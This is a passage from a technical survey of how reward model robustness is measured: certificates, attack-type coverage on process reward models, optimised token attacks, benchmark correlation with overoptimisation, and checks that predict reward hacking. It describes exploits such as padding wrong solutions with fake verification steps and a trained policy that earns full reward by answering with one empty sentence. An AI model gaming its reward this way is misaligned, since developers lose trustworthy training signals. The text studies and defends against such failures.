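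A certificate is a proof that no input in a stated set causes an error. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, compared certificates with attacks on the same classifiers. The attacker could replace every word of a film review with one of up to eight similar words, which gave the median review about 10³¹ variants. A genetic algorithm searched for a variant that the classifier got wrong. Three versions of a small convolutional network had these results:

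| Training | Still correct after the attack | Proved correct on every variant |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly substituted words | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| To make the proof succeed | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the two figures in each row. For the second network, it could be from 0.3% to 35.2%, since a stronger attack might succeed on more reviews and a better proof might cover more. The third network's robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point, but its accuracy on unedited reviews was 81%, compared with 89% for the standard network.

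### What text certificates cover

To compute interval bounds, Jia and colleagues take, for each word, the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all its permitted substitutes, then calculate the lowest and highest values each layer of the network could produce from those boxes. Suppose a word has two options, with embeddings (0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4), and the score is 2x₁ − 3x₂. The real scores are 0.1 and −0.2. The box also contains the points (0.2, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.1), which are not words, so the calculated range runs from −0.8 to 0.7. This range is valid but five times too wide, and the excess grows from layer to layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that on BERT, an early and fairly small language model, the intervals became too loose to use.

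Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box. It makes many randomly edited copies of a text, classifies each one and returns the majority label. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) made the copies by swapping words for similar ones. Two versions of a review that differ by a few synonyms produce many of the same random copies, so their votes can't differ much. If the edits can change any label's share of the vote by at most q, the winning label is safe whenever it leads by more than 2q. With BERT, this certified 87.35% of film reviews against synonym swaps. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, so BERT's own answer on a single text could still change.

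Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, delete random tokens instead, which gives certificates against insertions, deletions and substitutions. For a fixed deletion rate p, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the bound

change in vote share after r edits ≤ 1 − pʳ

Suppose there are two labels, p is 0.9 and the correct label gets 90% of the votes. Four edits can reduce its share by at most 34 points, to 56%, so it keeps its majority. Five edits could reduce it to 49%, so the certificate covers only four. To win 90% of the votes, the classifier has to recognise the right label from about a tenth of the text. Certification also takes a lot of computing. Huang and colleagues ran their classifier on 5,000 copies of each text.

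The permitted edits must still leave the correct answer unchanged, and no measure of distance between texts guarantees this. Huang and colleagues call edit distance "a syntactic surrogate" for preserved meaning. If the permitted edits include deleting "not" from a medical warning, the certificate would prove that a reward model is faulty, because its output stays the same when it should change.

Synonym lists are safer but much narrower, because they leave out insertions, deletions and rephrasing. They also can't be chained. Jia and colleagues found that linking each word to its neighbours, and those to their neighbours, would put 19,122 of 50,000 words in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

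### Certificates for reward models

No published certificate appears to cover edited responses for a full-size reward model. Smoothing could work in principle, because ranking a pair is a choice between two labels. *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing over synonyms to large language models that act as classifiers. But a developer would have to run the reward model thousands of times per pair, and existing reward models haven't learned to judge responses with most of their words missing. Even a certificate would cover only texts within a few edits of a given response, while a policy can write something completely different.

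The closest result concerns changes to the reward model's weights instead of the text. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from a group of responses to one prompt. Training makes a response more likely if its score is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. They calculate how far the weights of the reward model's last layer could move before a response crosses that average:

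radius = |score − group average| / ‖φ − average φ‖

where φ is the vector in which the network sums up the prompt and response. If a response scores 0.5 above average and its vector lies 2 units from the average vector, the radius is 0.25. This is the formula for a linear classifier's minimal distortion with the roles of weights and inputs swapped.

Ono and colleagues give responses with a small radius less influence on training, and in most settings their policies had the best win rate according to a gold model. But a large radius doesn't show that a score is right, because a reward model that rates a bad response far above average can have a large radius for it.

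### Sorting attacks into cells

Without a certificate, an evaluator can at least record which kinds of attack a search has tried. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, a preprint, ask how much such a record can prove. They start from correct solutions to maths problems and edit them so that the final answer becomes wrong. Their measure of damage is the exploit gain:

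- If the answer changed from right to wrong, the gain is the rise in the solution's score, or zero if the score didn't rise.
- If the answer didn't change from right to wrong, the gain is zero.

If a solution's score rises from 0.70 to 0.80 when its answer becomes wrong, the exploit gain is 0.10. A program checks the answers, so these attacks don't depend on a judge model that might make the same mistake as the target.

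The search sorts attacks into 25 cells, one for each combination of five edit types and five edit sizes. The types are an unjustified confident conclusion, added "verification" steps, formal-sounding language around the wrong answer, an unmentioned change to the final number, and repetition of the wrong answer. An algorithm called MAP-Elites repeatedly picks a stored attack, changes its type or size, and keeps the new version if it beats the best attack in its cell.

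Shihab and Afrin distinguish three kinds of coverage. Visitation coverage is the share of cells in which the search scored at least one valid attack. Exploit coverage is the share in which it found a positive gain. Robustness coverage is the share in which, after retraining, someone has proved an upper limit on the gain of every possible attack. A cell where the search scored valid attacks but found no positive gain counts only towards visitation coverage.

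### Coverage limits the average, not the worst case

Call the largest gain that any attack in a cell could achieve the cell's severity. Suppose a share ρ of the cells has a proven severity of at most ε after repair, and the severity of the others is at most U, including any increase that the repair itself caused. Then

average severity ≤ ρ · ε + (1 − ρ) · U

share of cells with severity above ε ≤ 1 − ρ

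worst severity ≤ max(ε, U)

Scores run from 0 to 1, so the maximum severity is U = 1. With 24 of 25 cells repaired to at most 0.02, the average severity is at most 0.06, and at most 4% of cells exceed 0.02. The worst severity could still be 1. Repairing more cells doesn't lower that limit until every cell is repaired, because the worst cell could be among those that remain.

Shihab and Afrin illustrate this with an artificial grid of 576 cells, assigning each cell a severity of up to 1. A search explored the grid, and the severity of every cell it reached was reduced to 0.017.

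| Cells repaired | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1.000 |
| 55% | 0.954 |
| 82% | 0.954 |
| 96% | 0.616 |
| 99.8% | 0.149 |
| 100% | 0.017 |

At 96% coverage, the worst severity was about ten times the roughly 0.06 expected if it fell in proportion to coverage. The experiment was set up so that repair was perfect, so it tests the arithmetic and not whether retraining works.

### Padding and the minimum score

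Shihab and Afrin then attacked Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model with 7 billion parameters, on 107 problems with 45 edits each. They found 44 exploits when they averaged the step scores, with a largest gain of 0.294, and one when they used the lowest step score. Most exploits added verification steps around the wrong answer.

As in *EST-PRM*, padding can raise a mean but not a minimum. Suppose a solution has three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, for a mean of 0.70. Adding three steps that each score 0.9 raises the mean to 0.80, while the minimum stays at 0.3. More steps like these would move the mean closer to 0.9 but never past it.

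An attacker can still raise the minimum by rewriting or deleting the step that scored 0.3. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, the search found 19 exploits under the minimum and 41 under the mean. The largest gain was 0.020 under the minimum and 0.232 under the mean.

Even padding that isn't deceptive can produce exploits. In a control experiment, every edit added 2 to the last number in the solution, and some edits also inserted empty filler or restated the goal. All 47 exploits came from edits that added filler or restated the goal. Edits that only damaged the solution, for example by dropping a step, never raised its score.

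Exploit counts can also mislead. A process reward model from the RLHFlow project had 645 exploits under the mean, with at least one in every cell, but its largest gain was 0.005. The Qwen model had exploits in only 10 of the 25 cells, so the RLHFlow model looks far more vulnerable by count, even though its gains were small enough to make it look far less vulnerable by that measure.

### Searches that missed exploits

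In the same study, several searches found nothing for reasons other than robustness. Shihab and Afrin found no exploits under the minimum score in a smaller run on 67 problems, but they found one in the larger run. When they tried every cell in turn with the same budget, they found exploits in 12 cells, so at least two of the cells that MAP-Elites left empty contained exploits.

An attempted audit of a Skywork model recorded no exploits because faulty code couldn't read the model's step scores and returned zero every time. Shihab and Afrin excluded the run. Defensive distillation had similarly looked robust because several attacks had no gradient to follow. A basic check is to run the same attack on a model with a known weakness and confirm that it succeeds.

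### Retraining and a fresh attack

Shihab and Afrin fine-tuned the Qwen model on exploits from half the problems, then ran a new search on the other 54. They repeated the training three times with different random seeds.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with an exploit | 14.8% | 3.7% to 7.4% |
| Average of the best gain per problem | 0.021 | 0.006 to 0.009 |
| Largest gain | 0.333 | 0.177 to 0.212 |

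The average gain fell by 57–72%, while the largest gain fell by 36–47%. The repaired model was also better at ranking correct solutions above corrupted ones, but its scores were less accurate as probabilities of correctness.

Training on random attacks worked at least as well as training on the MAP-Elites collection, so the benefit came from adversarial training in general. All the training exploits were of the verification type, so it is unclear whether the training would help against other types.

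An earlier repair with a simpler training objective looked almost complete. A new search found one exploit, with a gain of 0.0012, and none on MATH-500. But neither repair has a proven upper limit for any cell, so the proven robustness coverage is still zero.

### Why L and r are hard to know

A limit on the worst case requires some way to reason from tested attacks to untested ones. Shihab and Afrin prove that if every tested attack has a gain of at most ε after repair, then

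worst gain ≤ ε + L · r

The covering radius r is the largest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one. The Lipschitz constant L is the most the gain can change per unit of distance. If ε = 0.02, L = 0.5 and r = 0.2, no attack can gain more than ε + Lr = 0.12.

They tried the formula on the Qwen results, counting the distance between two cells as 1 if their attack types differ, plus a quarter for each level of difference in size. The largest change they observed per unit of distance was 0.46. With 5, 10, 15 or 20 cells tested, r was 1 and the formula gave 0.48. With all 25 tested, r was 0 and it gave 0.02.

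Shihab and Afrin say that the 0.02 is not a certificate. Two differently worded attacks in the same cell are at distance 0 from each other, so if their gains differ, no finite L satisfies the theorem.

Edit distance would distinguish the two wordings, but it makes both L and r large. L is large because changing one digit can make a step wrong, and a good process reward model should then lower that step's score sharply. A small L would indicate poor sensitivity. r is large because wrong solutions can be worded in countless ways, many of them hundreds of tokens from anything an evaluator has tested. Gains can't exceed 1, so even with r = 100 edits, the formula is uninformative unless L is below 0.01 per edit.

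A distance based on meaning might keep both L and r small, but someone would have to prove how fast the reward model's score can change as that distance grows. Measuring examples can't prove this, because the largest change per unit of distance in a sample is only a lower limit on L, and an untested pair may have a larger one. Likewise, the farthest attack anyone has thought of gives only a lower limit on r. Both estimates therefore tend to understate the worst case.

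## Whether the measures agree and predict reward hacking

Nobody can yet prove a useful limit on a reward model's worst error, so developers have to rely on tests they can run and hope that a model that passes will also resist reward hacking during training. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on whether that hope is justified. It applied three measures to a small set of process reward models: editing solutions to maths problems, searching for tokens that raise the scores of faulty solutions, and training policies on the models' scores.

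The reward models were two versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The Skywork models estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so Tiwari and colleagues used the last step's score. The Qwen model is designed to find the first wrong step, so they used the lowest step score. They ran all three tests only on the Qwen model. They left the small Skywork model out of the editing test and didn't train a policy on the large one's scores.

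### Style edits and broken logic

GPT-4o made eight kinds of edit to problems and solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people have marked where the reasoning goes wrong. Four kinds should leave the score alone, and four should lower it. The average changes were:

| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
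| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Changed numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption in the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| No question at all | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes in style barely moved the scores, but both models penalized broken logic inconsistently. The Skywork model's score fell by only 0.15 on average when a solution made an unfounded assumption. The Qwen model's score fell by 0.85 when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution, but by only 0.32 when the question was about something else. The second drop should surely be larger, because a solution about Jeff's walk to work is a worse answer to a question about ropes than to one about a slightly longer walk.

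The paper's text and table give conflicting results for the edit that uses unrelated questions. According to the text, the Skywork model reliably penalises this edit, with most changes near −0.8, and the Qwen model mostly does not. But the table gives average changes of −0.20 for Skywork and −0.32 for Qwen, and the Skywork average can't be right if most of its scores fell by 0.8, so it is unclear which model handles this edit better.

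A change in score near zero is also ambiguous. A solution that already contained an error and scored 0.05 had almost no room to fall. Some of the unfounded assumptions may also be harmless. In the paper's example, the edit adds the assumption that two numbers are greater than 20, and whether that spoils the solution depends on what follows.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these models detect fluency and don't verify reasoning. That fits the Skywork model fairly well but the Qwen model less well, because changing the numbers in a question lowered the score by 0.85 without making the solution any less fluent.

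### Tokens that raise the score of a wrong solution

For the second test, the team used a relaxation attack to search for a single token sequence that raised the average score of eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students. A growing penalty pushed the optimiser to settle on one token per position. The team then added the sequence to eight flawed solutions from the 2025 competition.

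The tokens came after the solution for the Skywork models. For the Qwen model, they came between the question and the solution, because tokens after the first wrong step would have had no effect.

| | No tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | New problems, no tokens | New problems, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
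| Qwen 7B | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The small Skywork model failed badly. The sequences that fooled it were mostly formatting tokens and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", and they worked almost as well on new problems.

The other two rows are harder to interpret. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the larger Skywork model's resistance to its size, and the Qwen model's to its use of the lowest step score. But on the Qwen model, the best single token the optimiser found left the score 0.3 lower than adding nothing. Perhaps adding any token before the solution lowers the score, or perhaps the optimiser was poor. An evaluator could find out by trying every token, which would take 1.2 million runs of the reward model for eight solutions and a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. On the larger Skywork model, attacks with 100 tokens did slightly worse than those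 with 50, although a good search should rarely do worse with more tokens. Both results are therefore weak evidence that the models resist attack.

The team also measured the volume of the high-scoring region around each sequence, on the theory that a wide peak is easier to exploit. For the small Skywork model, the volume was 1.50 around the optimised tokens and 0.69 around random ones. The Qwen model had the largest volume, 1.57 around optimised tokens and 0.42 around random ones, even though the attack on it had failed. In this experiment, volume and attack success therefore gave conflicting evidence about which model is vulnerable.

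### Policies trained on the same scores

Tiwari and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the AIME 2024 problems using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares responses to the same prompt. In their abstract, they report rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, and attribute 43% of the gain to style. These figures come from different reward models.

With the small Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no mistake, so its lowest step score is perfect.

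The 43% belongs to the small Skywork model. On AIME 2025 problems, it gave the original policy's solutions an average of 0.246 and the trained policy's solutions 0.641. After rephrasing, the trained policy's solutions averaged 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.43

The other 57% isn't necessarily better reasoning. It is only the part that survived one rephrasing, and it brought hardly any correct answers.

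This result casts doubt on the earlier style test. The larger Skywork model lost 0.02 on average when ordinary solutions were rephrased, while the smaller one lost 0.17, about eight times as much, when the trained policy's solutions were rephrased. Model size may explain part of the difference. But training should produce this pattern anyway, because it favours whatever wording the reward model overrates, and ordinary solutions contain little of that wording. A reward model that seems invariant to rephrasing on a benchmark can therefore still be sensitive to it on text from a policy trained against it.

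The low accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because such a small policy might have solved no more problems with a perfect reward. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so 3–4% is about one problem. Tiwari and colleagues trained only on the two reward models' scores, with no comparison run that rewarded correct answers. The inflated scores are still a clear failure, because a score that should estimate the chance of success was above 0.8 for solutions that were right at most 4% of the time.

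### What resistance to tokens predicted

The Qwen model resisted the optimised tokens but failed completely as a training target. The small Skywork model failed both tests. Two models are too few to establish a correlation, but the Qwen result shows that resistance to this attack doesn't guarantee a usable reward.

The explanation is probably that the attackers could change different things. The token attack had to keep the flawed solution, and the lowest step score tends to stay low as long as the wrong step is there. The policy could leave out every step, including the wrong one. Scoring by the lowest step limits what an attacker can gain by adding to a solution, as Shihab and Afrin found when they padded solutions for the same model, but an attacker can still gain by leaving steps out. Scoring one empty answer would probably have revealed this weakness, which a longer token search would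 have missed.

Removing the question in the editing test lowered the Qwen model's scores by only 0.07. In hindsight, this was a warning that a policy could stop answering the question and lose very little reward.

Other evidence suggests that resistance to attacks helps somewhat in training. Tamber and colleagues made reward models harder to fool with token swaps, and policies trained with these models were slightly better. Making the models even more resistant did not significantly improve the policies further.

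### Preference accuracy and the policies it should predict

Most developers choose a reward model by its preference accuracy on a benchmark. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls a full RLHF training run the gold standard for evaluation but prohibitively expensive, so developers need to know how well a cheaper score predicts the result of that run.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied this with ten reward models. All ten started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the team flipped a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model in turn served as the gold reward for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. The researchers measured how often the two models in a pair agreed on responses from RewardBench, then optimised a policy against the proxy with best-of-n and with PPO.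 They compared the result with a policy optimised against the gold reward:

share of the possible gain = (gold score with the proxy − starting gold score) / (gold score with the gold reward − starting gold score)

If the policy starts at 0 and reaches 2.0 after training on the gold reward but 1.5 after training on the proxy, the share is 0.75.

| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation with accuracy | 0.752 | 0.640 |
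| Spearman (rank) correlation with accuracy | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Average of 1/rank for the most accurate proxy | 0.633 | 0.517 |

Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which is a bit harsh for a correlation of 0.75. Squaring the Pearson correlations shows that accuracy accounts for about 57% of the variation with best-of-n and 41% with PPO. More practically, the last row measures where a developer's policy would rank among the nine if they picked the proxy with the highest accuracy. A value of 0.517 is about what one would get if that policy always came second, while a random pick would average 0.31.

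The correlation was much less reliable for particular kinds of prompt. Accuracy on maths problems had a rank correlation of 0.610 with the gain on maths under best-of-n, but only 0.145 under PPO. Accuracy on safety prompts predicted PPO's gain on chat prompts better than accuracy on chat prompts did (0.611 against 0.349).

The choice of responses to compare in the test also matters. Accuracy predicted best for best-of-n when the chosen responses were of middling quality and the rejected ones poor, and for PPO when the chosen responses were very good and the rejected ones middling. PPO moves the policy further, so more of the reward model's comparisons during the run are between good responses. Testing on five responses per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation a little, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO.

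These ten reward models differed only in how many labels the team had flipped. Reward models from different developers also differ in base model, data and systematic biases, so accuracy may predict less about them.

### When accuracy would be enough

Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy should imply in the simple case of independent, normally distributed noise, where quality never falls but only a share s of each gain in the proxy score is real. They solved for the relationship numerically, though their equations simplify to

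s = sin²(π · (accuracy − ½))

About 10% of each gain is real at 60% accuracy, half at 75%, and about 90% at 90%. If reward models erred only in this way, a developer could predict overoptimisation from accuracy alone.

Their results didn't follow this curve. When the reward model trained on unflipped labels served as the gold reward, gold scores hardly fell as best-of-n selection became stronger. When a model trained with 15% of its labels flipped served as the gold reward, gold scores fell for nearly all the proxies, including some with similar accuracy.

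### Benchmarks built to predict overoptimisation

Some benchmarks predict almost nothing because a reward model can easily pass them for the wrong reason. In the maths part of RewardBench, people wrote the correct solutions and a version of GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones. Wu and colleagues found that the answer format reveals which solution is correct. Length does too, because the human solutions average 219 tokens, while solutions that GPT-4o rewrites step by step average 407.

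*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a replacement called RewardMATH. Each problem has one correct solution, rewritten by a language model, and nine wrong ones from various models. A reward model passes only if it scores the correct solution above all nine wrong ones. *AceMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, reports accuracy above 95% on RewardBench's maths problems but around 30% or lower for most reward models on RewardMATH.

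Part of that fall comes from having to get all nine comparisons right. If the comparisons were independent, a reward model that got 87.5% of them right would pass only 30% of the problems. The change in ranking is more informative. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model that was near the top on RewardBench but scored lower on RewardMATH than the model at the bottom of the RewardBench ranking. It also overoptimised quickly under best-of-n. Across the models tested, higher RewardMATH scores went with better policies and less overoptimisation, while RewardBench scores were almost unrelated to either.

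To find out which features of the design mattered, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, reduced the overoptimisation curves to one number. They fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the gold reward and to the proxy score, and defined the degree of overoptimisation as

γ = area between the two curves / area under the gold curve

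Suppose the gold curve is d(0.6 − 0.2d), the proxy curve is d(0.6 − 0.05d), and optimisation stops at d = 2. The areas under the curves are 0.67 and 1.07, so γ is 0.4/0.67 = 0.6, compared with 0 for a perfect proxy.

The name is slightly misleading, because γ can be high without any fall in quality. If the gold reward always rose at half the proxy's rate, γ would be 1, even though more optimisation would always help. γ measures how much more the proxy reward rises than the gold reward over the whole range of optimisation.

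They measured γ for 14 reward models with up to 1,024 responses to each of 500 maths problems, which takes over 500,000 runs per reward model. The gold reward was either a strong process reward model or the correctness of the final answer. Lower γ correlated with better policies, and γ accounted for more than 70% of the variation in PPO results. γ also correlated strongly with best-of-n results, but this is partly circular because γ is calculated from best-of-n on the same 500 problems.

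They then tried 16 ways of building a cheaper test. These are the shares of the variation in γ that seven of them explained, with correctness as the gold reward and two different policies:

| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Mistral-based policy | Llama-based policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by a person | One by GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One GPT-4o rewrite | One by GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One GPT-4o rewrite | One by a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
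| One GPT-4o rewrite | One by GPT-4o in three styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| One GPT-4o rewrite | Three by random models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| One GPT-4o rewrite | Nine by random models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three by random models | Three by random models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

RewardBench uses the design in the first row. Most of the improvement came from taking the wrong solutions from many models. Adding more wrong solutions helped less, and restyling one solution three times hardly helped. Varied mistakes therefore seem to help more than varied wording, which is a bad sign for fixed tests that rewrite the same few responses in different styles.

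Kim and colleagues also warn against tuning a benchmark to match γ as closely as possible. One design explained close to 90% of the variation in γ but 74% of the variation in PPO results, compared with over 83% of the variation in PPO results for another design. They present this as an example of Goodhart's law, but the difference could easily be chance, because with 14 reward models the 95% interval around 74% runs from roughly 37% to 91%.

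Their design also worked better than RewardBench and RM-Bench on code and safety, this time with nine reward models and best-of-16. On safety, RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with performance, so a developer who picked the model with the highest score would have done worse than one who picked at random. Their design had a rank correlation above 0.6 on safety, though the linear relationship wasn't significant.

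### A benchmark that works for selection but not for training

The largest comparison is in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them real user queries that no earlier test had used. Each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones, except in one category where prompts have several right answers.

In the best-of-n test, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses per prompt on seven tasks, including maths, code and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark score and average performance was 0.87. That is impressive, although the benchmark is very similar to the test, since it involves picking the best of four responses instead of 16. The KL divergence from the starting policy is also only about 1.8.

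For training, they ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each time from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 over nine tasks before training. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, so a low benchmark score was a rough warning. But reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 that the same starting model reached with DPO.

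The exceptions were reward models that didn't match the policy. The trained policy was much worse if the reward model started from a different branch of the Llama family than the policy did, or had been trained on a different mixture of prompts. Some top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern, and the gap remained when Malik and colleagues weakened the KL penalty. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own base model, instead of using the finished reward model.

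These mismatches limit what Tamber and colleagues' or anyone else's results on one pairing can say about another.

Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, so the plateau between 49.8 and 68.5 shows peak quality, not how much quality falls afterward.

A high score on this benchmark is also weak evidence that a reward model can resist a determined search for adversarial text, since TOMPA's gibberish fooled the top-scoring model in its table every time.

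### Low error does not guarantee low regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study the same problem theoretically and show that low error on the training distribution doesn't guarantee low regret after optimisation. Regret is the difference in true quality between the best available policy and the one optimisation produces.

A short argument shows why. Let a policy's error be the average gap between score and true quality on its own responses. If the optimiser finds the policy with the highest score, then

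regret ≤ error of the best policy + error of the chosen policy

Both errors are on responses that these policies write, but the developer has measured the error on the training data. Multiplying the training error by C gives an upper bound on each of these errors, where C is the largest factor by which either policy makes a response more common than it was in the data. If C is 2, a small training error guarantees small regret. But C is a million if a policy always writes a response that made up one in a million of the training data.

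Suppose a reward model is exactly right except about one worthless response. That response has a probability of one in a million, and the reward model scores it 10 points above all the others. The average error is 0.00001 points, and the reward model would almost certainly have perfect accuracy on a benchmark of ordinary pairs. Without a penalty, the optimal policy writes only the worthless response.

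A KL penalty helps only if it is strong enough for the size of the error. If the policy starts from the training distribution and all other responses score the same, the optimal policy gives the worthless response a probability of about 2% at τ = 1 and 99.8% at τ = 0.5. The developer would have to choose τ without knowing that the 10-point error exists.

Accuracy can still be useful, because optimisation often stays close enough to the data for average error to matter, as the 0.87 for best-of-16 suggests. But the guarantee disappears because C can be enormous for text, and no test on a fixed set of responses can show how large it will become.

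### Testing on the policy's own failures

A more promising way to predict reward hacking is to look at the policy that will be trained. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this for robots, where the reward model scores camera images instead of text. One robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Its reward model, Robometer, scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. After training, the robot opened the middle drawer 10.2 percentage points more often and a wrong one 10.9 points more often.

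Here success rose along with the failure, so a developer watching only for a fall in quality would have missed the failure. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised success by 13.9 points and had no clear effect on wrong drawers.

The formula for the optimal policy predicts this. When optimisation is weak, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all outcomes. Wrong drawers averaged 0.61, successes 0.64 and all attempts 0.32, so wrong drawers and successes both became more common at the expense of attempts that achieved little, even though the reward model scored wrong drawers slightly lower than successes.

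Luo and colleagues turned this into a check by running the untrained policy a few hundred times, labeling each type of failure, and comparing the average rewards. The check correctly predicted whether training would make the failure more common in all nine of their studies, including seven where they made the prediction before training. In one set of drawer experiments, the change in wrong-drawer failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap in average reward, but only 0.10 with the reward model's ability to tell successes from those failures.

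The same formula applies to language models. If flattering answers get an average reward of 2.0 and all answers average 1.5, training should make flattery more common, even if honest answers average 3.0. Luo and colleagues cite Shapira and others (2026), who confirmed that flattery changes in the predicted direction under best-of-n.

The check covers only failures that the untrained policy already makes and that someone has thought to label, so it would miss a failure that occurs once in a million responses. Its advantage over a general benchmark is that it uses the responses from which training will start.

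### The measures side by side

Much of the disagreement arises because the measures differ in what can change and in who or what judges quality. The figures below for the work each measure takes come from the studies already described and would differ for other reward models. A "run" is one scoring of one response.

| Measure | What may change | Access needed | Who decides quality | Cost | Average or worst case | Sense of robustness |
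|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy | Nothing | Scores | Annotators or an answer checker, in advance | Two runs per pair | Average | Sensitivity |
| Fixed rewriting tests | Wording, layout or facts, from a set list | Scores | The original label, on the assumption that the edit preserves it | At most 167,000 runs for 28 edits | Average | Invariance, or sensitivity if the edits add faults |
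| Token-swap attacks | Tokens in an existing response | Scores, plus gradients for some attacks | The original label, usually without a new check | About 24 hours on an H100 for one gradient-guided test | Worst case that the search finds | Resistance to optimisation, near existing text |
| Attack models | The whole response | Scores | A second reward model or an assumption during the search, then people or a judge model | About 192 A100 hours for Adv-RM | Worst cases that the attack model finds | Resistance to optimisation |
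| Best-of-n until quality falls | The choice among a policy's responses | Scores | Gold reward | About 500,000 runs | Average at each level of optimisation | Resistance to optimisation |
| Policy training until quality falls | The whole response | Scores | Gold reward, at many checkpoints | About 192 A100 hours per run, plus judging | Average at each checkpoint | Resistance to optimisation |
| Coverage of attack types | Edits of each listed type and size | Scores | Answer checker | About 4,800 runs for 107 problems | Worst case found in each cell, with no limit on the rest | Resistance to optimisation, within the list |
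| Certificates | Any edit in a stated set | Weights for interval bounds, outputs for smoothing | Whoever chooses the permitted edits | Up to thousands of runs per text | Proven worst case within the set | Invariance |
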